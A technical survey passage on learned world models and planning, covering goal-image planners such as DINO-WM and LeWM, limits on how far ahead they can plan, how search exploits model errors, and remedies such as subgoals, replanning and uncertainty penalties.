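The theorem does not apply to an agent trained on a single goal. If the goal is to reach the east end of the corridor, "always east" is the best policy whether a step succeeds 60% or 95% of the time, so the success rate can't be inferred from the policy. MuZero can likewise play one game very well with a model that lacks everything irrelevant to winning. Richens and colleagues also prove that the theorem need not hold for agents whose goals all concern only the next step, because such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

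The proof requires good performance on only n suitably chosen goals. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the method worked even for agents that failed completely at some goals. The average error in the probabilities it recovered still fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

The theorem shows that the agent's behavior contains the information, but not that MuZero's dynamics function contains it or that the search uses it. An agent with an accurate model may also still plan badly. The proof assumes that the agent observes the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) aims to remove this restriction.

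Richens and colleagues also conclude that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one, because the agent must know which variables cause which. Two differences in setup may explain why Anand and colleagues' agents still did better on new levels than on new tasks. Procgen's new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, a much milder change than the theory considers. The agent controlling the robot arm also had to discover what each new task rewarded, whereas the agents in the theorem receive a complete description of their goal.

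## How far ahead can a model plan toward a goal image?

An agent given a goal image doesn't have to discover what earns a reward. DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel (LeWM) are trained without rewards to predict how scenes change, and they receive a goal image only after training. They can pursue goals their designers never considered, which MuZero cannot do. But they lack a learned value function to guide them when the goal is far away.

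### Three models trained without a reward

Each system has an encoder and a predictor, which correspond to MuZero's representation and dynamics functions. DINO-WM and LeWM train the predictor on recorded images and actions to bring its predicted latent state ẑ close to the encoding z of the real next image, by minimizing

‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖²

EfficientZero uses a similar loss, but also trains its model to predict rewards, values and policies, as MuZero does. A model that doesn't predict these can be trained on recordings without rewards or good behavior, as long as they are varied enough to cover what the planner will encounter.

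The systems differ mainly in their encoders. DINO-WM uses DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on about 124 million images, without further training. DINOv2 produces a vector for each patch of an image, which preserves the positions of objects. When Zhou and colleagues used a single vector for the whole image, the success rate on Push-T, a task that involves pushing a block into place, fell from 90% to 44%.

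V-JEPA 2-AC builds on V-JEPA 2, whose encoder learned from over a million hours of internet video. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that less than 62 hours of robot video was then enough to train a predictor for planning on real robot arms. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports success in new environments on tasks that require grasping, but the planner received subgoals.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains the encoder and the predictor together from raw images. This risks collapse. If the encoder gave every cell of the corridor the same vector, the predictor would make no errors, but the model would be useless. To prevent this, the method projects the latent states onto 1,024 random directions and penalizes any projection whose values don't follow a bell curve. A collapsed encoder would produce a single spike in every direction and receive a large penalty. The model,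 LeWM, has only 15 million parameters, trains on one GPU in a few hours and encodes each image in 192 numbers.

Like DINO-WM, LeWM plans by using the cross-entropy method (CEM) to minimize the latent distance to the goal image. It usually rolls out five predictor steps of five simulator steps each, so the planner looks 25 simulator steps ahead. DINO-WM is up to 48 times slower than LeWM because its latent states are larger.

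DINO-WM and LeWM both work well on nearby goals. DINO-WM reached 90% to 98% of its goals on four tasks, including Push-T goals at most 25 steps away. TD-MPC2 reached none of them when Zhou and colleagues trained it on the same recordings without a reward, because it relies on rewards to learn a useful latent state. LeWM did better than DINO-WM on Push-T but worse on TwoRoom, a simple navigation task with two rooms joined by a door. Maes and colleagues suspect that LeWM's bell-curve penalty is a poor fit for a scene with so little variety.

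A model that accepts any goal image can still be unreliable in new situations. DINO-WM succeeded 82% of the time after the walls and doors had moved, but only 34% of the time with blocks of unfamiliar shapes. A model trained without a reward can also miss details. Maes and colleagues found that LeWM's prediction error rose significantly when an object suddenly jumped to another place, but not when it changed color. If the owner of the two keys wants the blue one, LeWM's planning cost may be almost the same for a plan that fetches it as for one that fetches the red key.

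MuZero's values increase closer to the rewarded exit, but latent distance measures only how differently the encoder represents two images. LeWM's training does not require this distance to grow with the number of steps between the images.

### Measuring the plannable range

Alrasheed and colleagues measured how far ahead such models can separate good actions from bad ones. They stopped an expert demonstration on a simulated robot arm, took the expert's next five control steps, and drew 100 random sequences of the same length. One control step is two simulator actions. The model predicted the outcome of every sequence, and each sequence's score was its closest approach to the image the expert reached L control steps later:

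J_L(a) = min_{1≤k≤K} [1 − cos(ẑ_{t+k}(a), z_{t+L})]

K is the rollout length and L is the distance to the target. The expert percentile is the number of the 100 random sequences that score better than the expert's, and it would average 50 by chance. The plannable range is the largest tested L at which the average expert percentile is at most 10.

With a five-step rollout, the range was ten control steps for two of the five encoders tested, DINOv2 and V-JEPA 2.1, and five for the other three. The expert needed between 16 and 53 control steps to finish a task, typically about 33. The range depends on the threshold. A threshold of 5 gives ranges of zero to five steps, and a threshold of 20 gives five to twenty, all shorter than a typical task.

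Recordings of a real robot showed a similar pattern, with ranges of zero to five recorded steps. The released V-JEPA 2-AC model favored the recorded actions one step ahead but was close to chance at ten. V-JEPA 2-AC was trained on a different dataset, so this result is better evidence of how it transfers to another robot than of how it performs on familiar ones.

A predictor with 81 times as many parameters made better predictions, but its plannable range was still ten steps. For V-JEPA 2.1, training on five-step rollouts instead of one-step rollouts extended the range from five steps to ten, but training on twenty-step rollouts extended it no further. Using a longer rollout during planning did extend it. The table shows expert percentiles for V-JEPA 2.1 with five-step training, averaged over four tasks involving doors and drawers.

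| Rollout length K | Target 5 steps ahead | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 32.9 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The percentiles of zero are less impressive than they look, because random actions are easy to beat. When Alrasheed and colleagues compared the expert's actions with altered versions of them instead, the percentile for a 20-step rollout rose to 12 with moderate changes and 25 with smaller ones. A model can therefore distinguish a sensible plan from random actions at this distance and still be unable to pick the best of several similar plans.

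### When even perfect prediction fails

To test whether prediction errors caused the failures, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the model with the real simulator. They scored each candidate by the true distance of the hand and the objects from the target. With a five-step rollout, success on sixteen tasks was 92% when the target was five steps ahead but 41% when it was twenty steps ahead.

Suppose the corridor bends back on itself, so that the goal is three meters away through a wall but twenty steps away along the corridor. The right route starts by moving away from the goal. A planner that looks five steps ahead will choose to stay near the wall, however accurate its predictions are. A twenty-step rollout covers the whole route, so the plan that ends at the goal gets the best score. The same problem arises when a robot arm has to move around a handle before grasping it.

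With the learned model, success was 76% for targets five steps ahead and 40% for those twenty steps ahead. The simulator's advantage almost disappeared at the longer distance. But prediction errors matter again once the rollout is long enough to reach the target. On eight tasks with targets twenty steps ahead, a twenty-step rollout raised success from 17% to 37% with the learned model, and from 4% to 55% with the simulator. Part of this difference may come from how plans were scored, since the simulator's planner used true positions and the learned model's used latent distance.

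The following results are for complete tasks with V-JEPA 2.1. The goal image was the last frame of an expert's run from the same starting arrangement.

| Target | Rollout | New observations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal image | 5 steps | none after the first | 23% |
| Goal image | 5 steps | after every step | 30% |
| Goal image | 30 steps | none after the first | 36% |
| Goal image | 30 steps, same computation as for 5 | after every step | 47% |
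| Goal image | 30 steps, six times the computation | after every step | 52% |
| Expert subgoals 5 steps ahead | 5 steps | after every step | 76% |

Replanning added 16 points to the 30-step rollout but only 7 to the five-step rollout. The five-step rollout gained less because a new observation corrects the robot's estimate of where it is but does not make a distant target easier to judge. When the goal image came from another run, in which the objects could be in different places, even replanning with the 30-step rollout succeeded only 32% of the time. A user's photograph could easily show the objects in different places too.

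The subgoals came from an expert who had already solved the same episode, so the 76% success rate doesn't show how well the model plans on its own. But success also depended on training the predictor. In a smaller experiment with such subgoals, an untrained predictor succeeded in 0.8% of episodes and trained ones in 76%. This suggests the model can control the robot over short stretches if something else finds the route.

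Alrasheed and colleagues also used the model to choose among eight action sequences proposed by a vision-language-action policy, a network that maps images and instructions directly to robot actions. Like MuZero's policy prior, this policy limits the search to plausible actions. Using the model to choose raised success from 65% to 77%, again with expert subgoals. On tasks with new objects or motions, success rose only from 2.5% to 6%, because the model could not choose a good sequence when all the proposals were poor.

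### When latent distance stops measuring progress

In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) studied LeWM's planning objective on TwoRoom. A published reproduction of LeWM reached 94% of goals 25 simulator steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Prediction error is not an obvious explanation for the drop, because planning never extended more than 25 steps ahead, and even at 75 steps the model's error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

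Singh then encoded thousands of pairs of positions and compared their latent distance with their true distance.

| True distance | Average latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Beyond about 80 units from the goal, latent distance hardly changes, and beyond about 120 it falls. An agent 200 units from its goal would on average increase its planning cost by moving to within 110 units. Consistent with this, 26 of the 37 failed episodes ended farther from the goal than they began.

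The latent state did contain the agent's position, which a linear function could recover with an average error of 1.7 units. Singh therefore kept the encoder and predictor fixed and changed only the planning cost. One replacement was the distance between the recovered positions. Another was a small network trained to predict how many steps apart two frames from the same recording were. The table gives success on goals 100 steps away, including results with the official LeWM weights. Each figure comes from 50 episodes.

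| Planning cost | Reproduction | Original weights |
|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between recovered positions | 88% | 70% |
| Predicted number of steps | 98% | 34% |

In the reproduction, the predicted number of steps worked best because it accounted for the wall, even though it tracked straight-line distance less well than the recovered positions did. For two positions the same distance apart, the network predicted 24% more steps when the wall was in between. The distance between recovered positions does not account for the wall, and the original latent distance was 4% lower when the wall was in between.

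With the original weights, the ranking of the two new costs reversed. That model's one-step error was more than three times as large, so its predicted latent states differed more from the encoded images on which the step-counting network had trained. The network's error rose by 74% when it was given predicted states. Singh retrained it on both encoded images and predicted states, which reduced the increase to 11%, but success was still only 34%. The recovered positions may have worked better because a linear function is less likely to produce extreme outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

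Singh, an independent researcher, tested four models, each trained once, in a single environment. The better a model's latent distance tracked true distance, the more often it reached distant goals. But the models also differed in how many past frames they used, how they represented actions and how they scaled pixel values, so the cause is uncertain. Singh also states that models with less accurate predictions succeeded more often, but the reported figures only partly support this. The most successful model had the largest one-step error, but the least successful did not have the smallest.

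### Is the rollout too short or the cost wrong?

Alrasheed and colleagues attribute planning failures to rollouts that end before the target, while Singh attributes them to a cost function that does not measure progress. Both explanations can be right if latent distance tracks progress well near the goal but poorly far from it. If the rollout reaches the goal, the cost function only has to identify plans that arrive there. The rollout can stop earlier, as it does in MuZero's search, if the cost function measures the remaining steps.

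Each set of experiments also limits what can be concluded from the other. Singh's planner looked only 25 steps ahead and reached 98% of goals 100 steps away, so the rollout does not always have to extend to the goal. The 41% success rate with the real simulator shows that knowing every position exactly isn't enough, because a state can be close to the target and still be many steps from reaching it. In TwoRoom this happens because of one wall, while a robot arm has to make detours in many tasks.

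It is unclear whether a learned cost would help as much with a robot arm. Alrasheed and colleagues tried scoring functions learned from demonstrations and found that cosine distance worked at least as well in closed-loop control. They give few details, so their result doesn't rule out a better method, but it is a reason not to expect 98% elsewhere.

Broader evidence suggests that latent distance is unreliable far from the goal. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, measured how often latent distance correctly identified which of two neighboring states was closer to the goal. For LeWM in a maze, accuracy fell from 99% one move from the goal to 59% six moves away (chance is 50%). Five other image representations, including DINOv2, V-JEPA 2 and raw pixels, lost accuracy in much the same way, and more training barely helped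 LeWM. The weakness therefore seems to come from comparing whole images when walls and corridors separate the locations they show, rather than from any particular encoder.

They also found a problem that occurs even near the goal, because a robot arm takes up more of the image than the object it handles. In a planner based on DINOv2, moving only the hand by 5 cm changed the cost 2.6 to 14 times as much as leaving the object just outside its target zone. The planner could therefore lower the cost more by matching the arm's pose than by finishing the task. This may explain why Min and colleagues found that the cost did not usefully rank even the true outcomes when a robot arm moved a cube.

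With exact simulation, this planner solved none of 72 object-handling episodes when it aimed at the final image, but solved 65 when it aimed at a demonstration frame 20 steps ahead. The arm's pose and the object's position changed together in the demonstration, so matching the next pose usually moved the object as well.

### Learned temporal distance

A function that predicts the number of steps between two images is close to a value function for every goal, because if each step has a reward of -1, the value of a state is minus the number of steps to the goal. The function gives the planner an estimate similar to MuZero's value, but the goal doesn't have to be fixed during training. It can be learned from recordings alone, without reward or position labels.

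The learned cost's accuracy depends on how the recorded agent behaved. Suppose the corridor robot walked from cell 2 to cell 1, back to cell 2 and on to cell 3. The recording puts the starting frame three steps from the frame in cell 3, although one step would have been enough. If the robot wandered more in some parts of the corridor than in others, the learned cost would make those parts look farther from the goal. The 34% result with LeWM's original weights shows that the cost must also be accurate on the predicted latent states that the planner scores.

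### Predicting several steps at once

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Next Step*, attribute failure on distant goals to compounding error. They trained a model like LeWM to take a sequence of one to five actions and predict the resulting latent state directly. The model uses one transformer for all sequence lengths, whereas Asadi and colleagues had trained a separate function for each. Training starts with one-step predictions and gradually adds longer ones, because training on every length from the start generally gave worse results.

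The planner can then cover its rollout in a few jumps of different lengths. The table compares this approach with LeWM and reports the result of the best jump schedule for each task and distance.

| Task | Goal distance | LeWM | Variable-length model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 25 steps | 90% | 94% |
| Push-T | 100 steps | 8% | 12% |
| Moving a cube | 100 steps | 42% | 50% |
| TwoRoom | 100 steps | 36% | 68% |

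Choosing the best schedule for each of the twelve combinations of task and distance after testing improves success by an average of 13 percentage points, but this overstates the method's benefit. The best single schedule improves success by about 9 points, and it was also chosen using the test results. The agents had only 50 steps to reach goals that the recorded agent took up to 100 steps to reach, so some failures may be due to a lack of time.

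The improvement on TwoRoom doesn't establish that compounding error was the cause. The new model still planned only 25 simulator steps ahead and minimized latent distance. Du and colleagues trained its encoder along with the predictor, so learning to predict several steps ahead may also have made latent distance a better measure of progress. Comparing latent distance with true distance, as Singh did, could test this. On Push-T, success at 100 steps remained so low that better prediction alone is clearly not enough.

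### Finding subgoals in recorded data

Expert subgoals work well but require an expert. Graph Anchors, a method from Sakib and colleagues, instead takes subgoals from the model's training data. It samples a frame every five steps from each recording and links consecutive frames. It also links frames from different recordings if their latent states are closer than those of two typical consecutive frames. Latent distance is reliable at this short range.

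Suppose one recording shows the corridor robot walking from cell 0 to cell 3, and another shows it walking from cell 3 to cell 6. No recording covers the whole corridor, but the two frames of cell 3 connect these recordings. The planner finds the shortest path through the graph from the current image to the goal image, then uses a frame a few links ahead on that path as a subgoal. It scores each plan by how close the plan comes to the subgoal at any point, so the robot doesn't have to stop there. After the robot acts, the planner takes a new observation and picks the next subgoal.

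Sakib and colleagues applied this to LeWM without retraining it.

| Task | Goal distance | LeWM | With Graph Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 75 steps | 31% | 93% |
| Medium maze | 200 steps | 13% | 85% |
| Large maze | 400 steps | 8% | 87% |
| Push-T | 150 steps | 5% | 71% |
| Moving a cube | 150 steps | 19% | 39% |

In the medium maze, almost all of the improvement came from aiming at the nearer target. The new way of scoring plans did not help when the planner still aimed at the distant goal. Doubling the rollout length did not help either, probably because even the longer rollout ended far short of the goal. At this distance, a policy trained to imitate the recorded actions for a given goal succeeded 51% of the time, much more often than LeWM's own planner.

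Push-T required a further change. Two images can look similar even when the block is in slightly different positions, so a path that switches between recordings may require the block to move without a push. With the settings used for mazes, success was only 30%. Counting each switch as three recorded moves and choosing nearer subgoals raised success to 71%. But with these settings, success was only 13% in the large maze, where a path has to combine many recordings. The user therefore has to know which kind of task the robot faces to choose the settings.

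The underlying model must also be able to reach the subgoals. DINO-WM with Graph Anchors succeeded only 20% of the time in the medium maze because it could not reliably reach subgoals six links away. Retraining the large-maze LeWM reduced success from 87% to 76%. In the cube task, many attempts failed before the arm touched the cube, and a recorded route couldn't make up for the missing skill.

The method depends on the recordings together covering a route to the goal, but no single recording has to cover the whole route. With only 1% of the medium-maze recordings, it reached 63% of the goals, but success fell to 6% without links between recordings. When the graph contains no path to the goal, the planner aims directly at the distant goal image.

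## Does a longer search find better plans or exploit the model's errors?

Even with a nearby subgoal, CEM chooses among thousands of action sequences using only the model's predictions. A longer search can improve that choice or exploit the model's errors, depending on how those errors are spread over the plans.

### Why the winning plan looks better than it is

Suppose 100 plans are each worth 1, and the model's estimate of each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, so the chosen plan's estimated value averages about 1 + 2.5 × 0.2 = 1.5, although the plan is worth 1.

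For N equally good plans, each with value V and an error of standard deviation σ,

E[V̂ of the winner] − V = m_N σ

where m_N is the average of the largest of N standard normal draws. It is about 1.5 for 10 plans, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler.

When all the plans are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the planner picks. Exaggerated predictions do harm when there is a better plan whose value the model predicts accurately. For example, the planner would usually reject a familiar plan worth 1.2 in favor of a worse plan with a predicted value of 1.5.

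Plans normally differ in true value too. If their true values are also normally distributed, with standard deviation τ, the winner's average lead over a typical plan is

predicted lead = m_N √(τ² + σ²)
true lead = m_N τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

With τ and σ both 0.2, the best-looking of 100 plans has a predicted lead of 0.71 and a true lead of 0.35. With 1,000 plans, the leads are 0.92 and 0.46. The gap between the predicted and true leads is wider in the larger search, but the chosen plan is still better. So the optimizer's curse alone doesn't explain why a longer search would make the result worse.

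Correlated errors can help or hurt. An error that affects all plans equally doesn't change their order. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the winner among 100 equally good plans is overrated by only 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 2.5 if the errors are independent. But a model that doesn't include the glass partition in the corridor overrates every plan that goes through the glass, and only those plans. CEM makes this worse because it draws each new round of candidates around the previous winners, so once plans through the glass score best, later rounds contain little else.

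### How more search can make a plan worse

A longer search can do damage when a few bad plans have very large errors. Suppose 5% of random plans reach the goal, and the model gives them a score of 1. One plan in 1,000 fails, but the model gives it a score of 2. All other plans fail and score 0. A planner that draws plans at random and executes the one with the highest score would get these results:

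| Plans compared | Model predicts success | Plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41% | 40% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 90% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 37% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | under 0.01% |

A short search finds a good plan before it reaches one whose predicted success is much too high. If the search runs long, it almost always reaches both and picks the overrated plan. Predicted success keeps rising as this happens, so the mistake can't be detected from the planner's own predictions.

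Tree search has the same weakness. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* that as a search in a learned model gets longer, its values converge on those of the best policy in the model. Where the model is inaccurate, that policy can be arbitrarily bad in the real environment.

### Executing the plan after every round

Tian and colleagues executed the plan after every round of search, always from the original starting position, because success rates with replanning don't show how lengthening a single search affects the plan. On Wall, a task that requires steering through a door, CEM's success rate with DINO-WM fell from 56% after 11 rounds to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60.

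The predicted cost fell throughout the search, by a factor of 30 to 200 on the three tasks studied most closely. The true cost, computed from the image the simulator actually reached, was lowest early in the search and then rose.

They also executed 50 candidates from a single round on Wall. At round 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By round 20, only 44% did, so most of the difference in predicted cost was model error. This is to be expected as a search narrows, because the surviving candidates become more alike in true quality and model error makes up more of the predicted difference between them.

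Tian and colleagues then tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. JEPA-WM is another world model used to plan in latent space. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) is a planner that samples action sequences, as CEM does, but gives more weight to those with lower predicted costs when it averages them. The table shows how many problems the plan solved after at least one round, and how many of those the final plan failed to solve.

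| Task | Planner | Model | Share lost | Lost, out of those solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI | DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM | DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | CEM | LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | MPPI | JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | MPPI | LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM | LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Wall | CEM | JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
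| Push-T | CEM | LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | CEM | LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI | LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| Push-T | CEM | JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| Push-T | CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

In seven combinations, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. All three Push-T combinations are among these six, which fits the earlier finding that a larger search greatly improved single plans on that task.

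The share of solved problems later lost can exaggerate the harm, because a search may lose one problem while solving another. On Cube, CEM lost 16% of the problems it had solved at some point, but its overall success rate fell only from a peak of 68% to 64%. On Wall, the losses were much larger than the gains. CEM solved 82% of the Wall problems in at least one round, but no single round solved more than 56%, so stopping at the best fixed round would still miss many of them.

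### Can the model recognize its bad plans?

Tian and colleagues tried to identify the failed plans without executing them. They measured how often a score ranks a randomly chosen failed plan as more suspicious than a successful one. The result is 1 if the score always does so and 0.5 if it does no better than random guessing.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
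| Distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Checking whether the predicted future resembles the training data doesn't work as a test for failed plans, because the planner has already selected for a final state that looks like the goal. On Wall, the predicted endings of all but one of the failed plans were as close to the training data as a real image would be. The planned actions were a slightly better sign of failure on Wall, where many of them were unusually large. On Cube, most failed plans used ordinary actions in combinations whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

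### A fault in the Wall data

The results on Wall partly reflect faulty training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored position labels record only one. DINO-WM learned from both, so its predicted positions change by half as much as they should. Its validation loss looked normal. In the failed plans, the search exploited this error by using actions that were too large.

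When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected labels, CEM's success rose from 39% to 82%, and the share of solved problems it lost fell from 52% to 5%. Fine-tuning on the original labels reached only 42% on a subset of 50 problems, so the improvement came from the correction, not the extra training.

A 52% loss is therefore a poor estimate of how often CEM exploits a model trained on sound data. The seven combinations that lost many problems include all four on Wall and three of the nine on other tasks. The Wall result is still a useful warning, because an ordinary check of prediction error didn't reveal a fault that the planner exploited on almost half of all problems.

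### Is CEM robust to model errors?

In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) describe CEM as more robust to model errors than gradient-based planning. A gradient-based planner computes how a small change in each action would alter the predicted cost, then changes all the actions in the direction that lowers it. The researchers measured the true cost minus the predicted cost during planning and found that this difference grew steadily for the gradient-based planner but was practically zero for CEM.

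Those measurements came from 50 trajectories on PointMaze with DINO-WM. Tian and colleagues also found that CEM lost none of the 50 problems it solved with the same model and task. The two results agree, but CEM did lose problems on Wall, Reacher and Cube, so the finding doesn't generalize to every task.

An older study found a similar pattern with models that predict physical states instead of images. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) compared predicted and actual rewards in two simulated control tasks. In Cart Pole, neither the gradient-based planner nor CEM exploited the model's errors. In Half-cheetah, a running task with more action dimensions, the gradient-based planner exploited them severely, and CEM did so less but still noticeably.

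### Wrong values with exact rules

A perfect model of the rules wouldn't remove the problem, because the search also depends on learned values. KataGo, an open-source Go program, provides a test of this because it searches with the exact rules. It trains against itself in much the same way as AlphaZero. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat one fixed version of KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

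The opponent won 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move (a visit is roughly one simulation), enough for superhuman play. Human amateurs could beat the opponent, so it didn't win by being good at Go. In the games KataGo lost, it typically estimated its winning chance at over 99% for most of the game, and often didn't detect the danger until one move before losing a large group of stones.

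More search helped KataGo, but slowly. The opponent won 82% of games when KataGo used a million visits and 72% when it used ten million. Ten million visits would take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. On Wall, more search had the opposite effect. With exact rules, each additional step of search can replace an estimated value with what actually follows, so a deep enough search will eventually find the mistake. A deeper search in a learned model can keep repeating the mistake, because it still relies on the model's predictions of what follows.

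Later defenses made KataGo harder to beat without solving the problem. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new opponents against three kinds of defended program, each using 65,536 visits per move:

| Defense | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|
| Extra training on positions from earlier losses | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive opponents | 42% |
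| A vision transformer in place of the usual convolutional network | 78% |

All three programs usually beat the original opponent, but new opponents could still defeat them with variations of the same tactic. Some of the new attacks also failed against longer searches. One opponent won 81% of games against the program that had gone through nine rounds of defensive training when that program used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096.

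Neither group tested MuZero, but like KataGo it learns its Go values from self-play, and it also has to use a learned model. These losses required an opponent that deliberately steered toward misjudged positions, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary games would reach such positions. Single-agent planning needs no opponent, because the planner itself searches for situations that the model overrates.

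### Shorter rollouts

One remedy is to use fewer predictions from the model and rely on a learned value sooner. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) choose the rollout length separately for each state. They assume that the rewards are known, and show that the error a learned model adds to an H-step value estimate is at most

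K Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} γ^{t+1} E[W(s_t)]

W is the distance between the real and predicted next states, and K measures how quickly the estimated value can change between nearby states. The agent can learn the sum from recorded steps the same way it learns a value, with W in place of the reward. It then averages the estimates for different rollout lengths h, weighting each in proportion to exp(−error/temperature).

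For example, if the estimated errors for rollouts of 0, 1 and 2 steps are 0, 0.1 and 1, a temperature of 0.2 gives the rollouts weights of 62%, 38% and 0.4%. The agent then uses the model's first step but makes almost no use of the second.

Xiao and colleagues tested a method that adapts its rollout length, using a four-room maze and a model that was perfect in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. The method used long rollouts in the accurate rooms and short ones near the bad room. It did better than both the model-free baseline and the fixed-length baseline, which diverged.

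These rollouts produced training targets for values, so the experiment doesn't test whether adaptive lengths prevent a planner from choosing bad actions. The method also learns about model error only where it has data, and the most overrated plans may be outside that data. Shortening rollouts may not be enough, since the plans Tian and colleagues executed on Wall, Cube and TwoRoom covered only five predicted latent states. Much shorter rollouts would also make distant goals harder to reach without a reliable value or subgoal.

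### Replanning

Replanning makes a bad plan less harmful because the agent can observe the result and try again. Tian and colleagues found that replanning raised CEM's success rate from 64% to 70% on Cube and from 77% to 85% on TwoRoom. On Wall, the rate rose from 39% to 88%, but part of that gain came from shorter searches. The replanning test stopped each search after ten rounds, before the plans had deteriorated much, and the first plan alone solved 54% of the problems.

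Replanning doesn't stop the planner from exploiting the model's errors, and can give it more opportunity to do so. Boney and colleagues point out that if each search starts from the previous solution, the planner in effect keeps optimizing the same plan over many steps. The model's errors can then have more influence than in a single search. Starting each search from scratch would avoid this but discard the previous solution.

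The benefit of replanning also depends on whether the agent can recover. A robot that has walked up to a glass partition can turn around, but one that has dropped a fragile object can't undo the mistake with a better plan. Replanning also adds computation, because each new search evaluates another set of candidates.

### Penalties for unfamiliar plans

Another approach is to lower a plan's score when the model's prediction is probably unreliable. MuZero's policy prior has a similar effect because it keeps most simulations on actions that are common in the training data. Planners without a prior can use an explicit penalty instead.

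Boney and colleagues trained a denoising autoencoder, a network that receives a corrupted piece of a trajectory and tries to restore the original. It makes small corrections to familiar trajectories and larger ones to unfamiliar ones. They subtracted the size of these corrections from the predicted return G:

G_reg = G − α Σ ‖g(x) − x‖²

Here x is a short piece of the planned trajectory, g(x) is the network's corrected version, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

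On Half-cheetah with replanning, the penalty raised CEM's average return about 18%, from 10,955 to 12,967, though the results varied widely. The gradient-based planner failed completely without the penalty but scored 12,796 with it. The penalty made no noticeable difference in Cart Pole, where there was no exploitation to prevent.

The Half-cheetah model was already an ensemble, a group of networks trained to make the same prediction. Their predictions often differ where data are scarce, so the differences can measure uncertainty. But the networks can also all make the same wrong prediction, especially when they are trained on the same faulty data. Tian and colleagues penalized differences between the predictions of the released DINO-WM predictor and four retrained ones in the Wall environment. CEM's success rate rose from 39% to 61%, still below the 82% it achieved after they corrected the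 position labels. Using an ensemble also requires training several predictors and running all of them on every candidate plan.

Both kinds of penalty discourage good plans that are unfamiliar. A robot that has only walked west may avoid the better east exit because its model is uncertain about the route. An agent that keeps learning therefore also needs a way to explore.

### Uncertainty inside a tree search

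*Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* adds an estimate of uncertainty to MuZero's search. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, as opposed to chance in the environment. The search stores a variance for each predicted reward and value, and passes these back toward the root along with the values. If the errors along a branch are independent, then

variance of the return = variance of the reward + γ² × variance of the return from the next state

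Suppose the model predicts a return of 2 for the corridor's side door. The reward for entering it has a variance of 0.01, the value beyond it has a variance of 0.25, and γ is 0.9. The return then has a variance of 0.01 + 0.81 × 0.25 = 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.46.

If two simulations go through the door and each has a standard deviation of 0.46, Oren and colleagues also assign their average a standard deviation of 0.46, because both predictions come from the same model and may share the same error. Treating the errors as independent would reduce it to 0.33. With their method, a longer search can't make the agent confident merely by repeating similar predictions.

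The search adds β times the standard deviation to the mean value of each action. Suppose going east has a predicted return of 1.458 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The choice then depends on β:

| β | Score of east | Score of the side door |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.36 | 1.08 |
| 0 | 1.46 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 2.92 |

A negative β would make the robot go east, whereas a positive β makes it investigate the door and collect data that can correct the model's error.

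Oren and colleagues tested only the exploratory version. In Deep Sea, a grid where only one sequence of moves leads to the large reward, ordinary AlphaZero and MuZero were practically unable to find that sequence. Agents that used uncertainty in the search found it, and needed less experience than agents that estimated uncertainty without searching. An AlphaZero version also needed far less experience to write one of two short computer programs.

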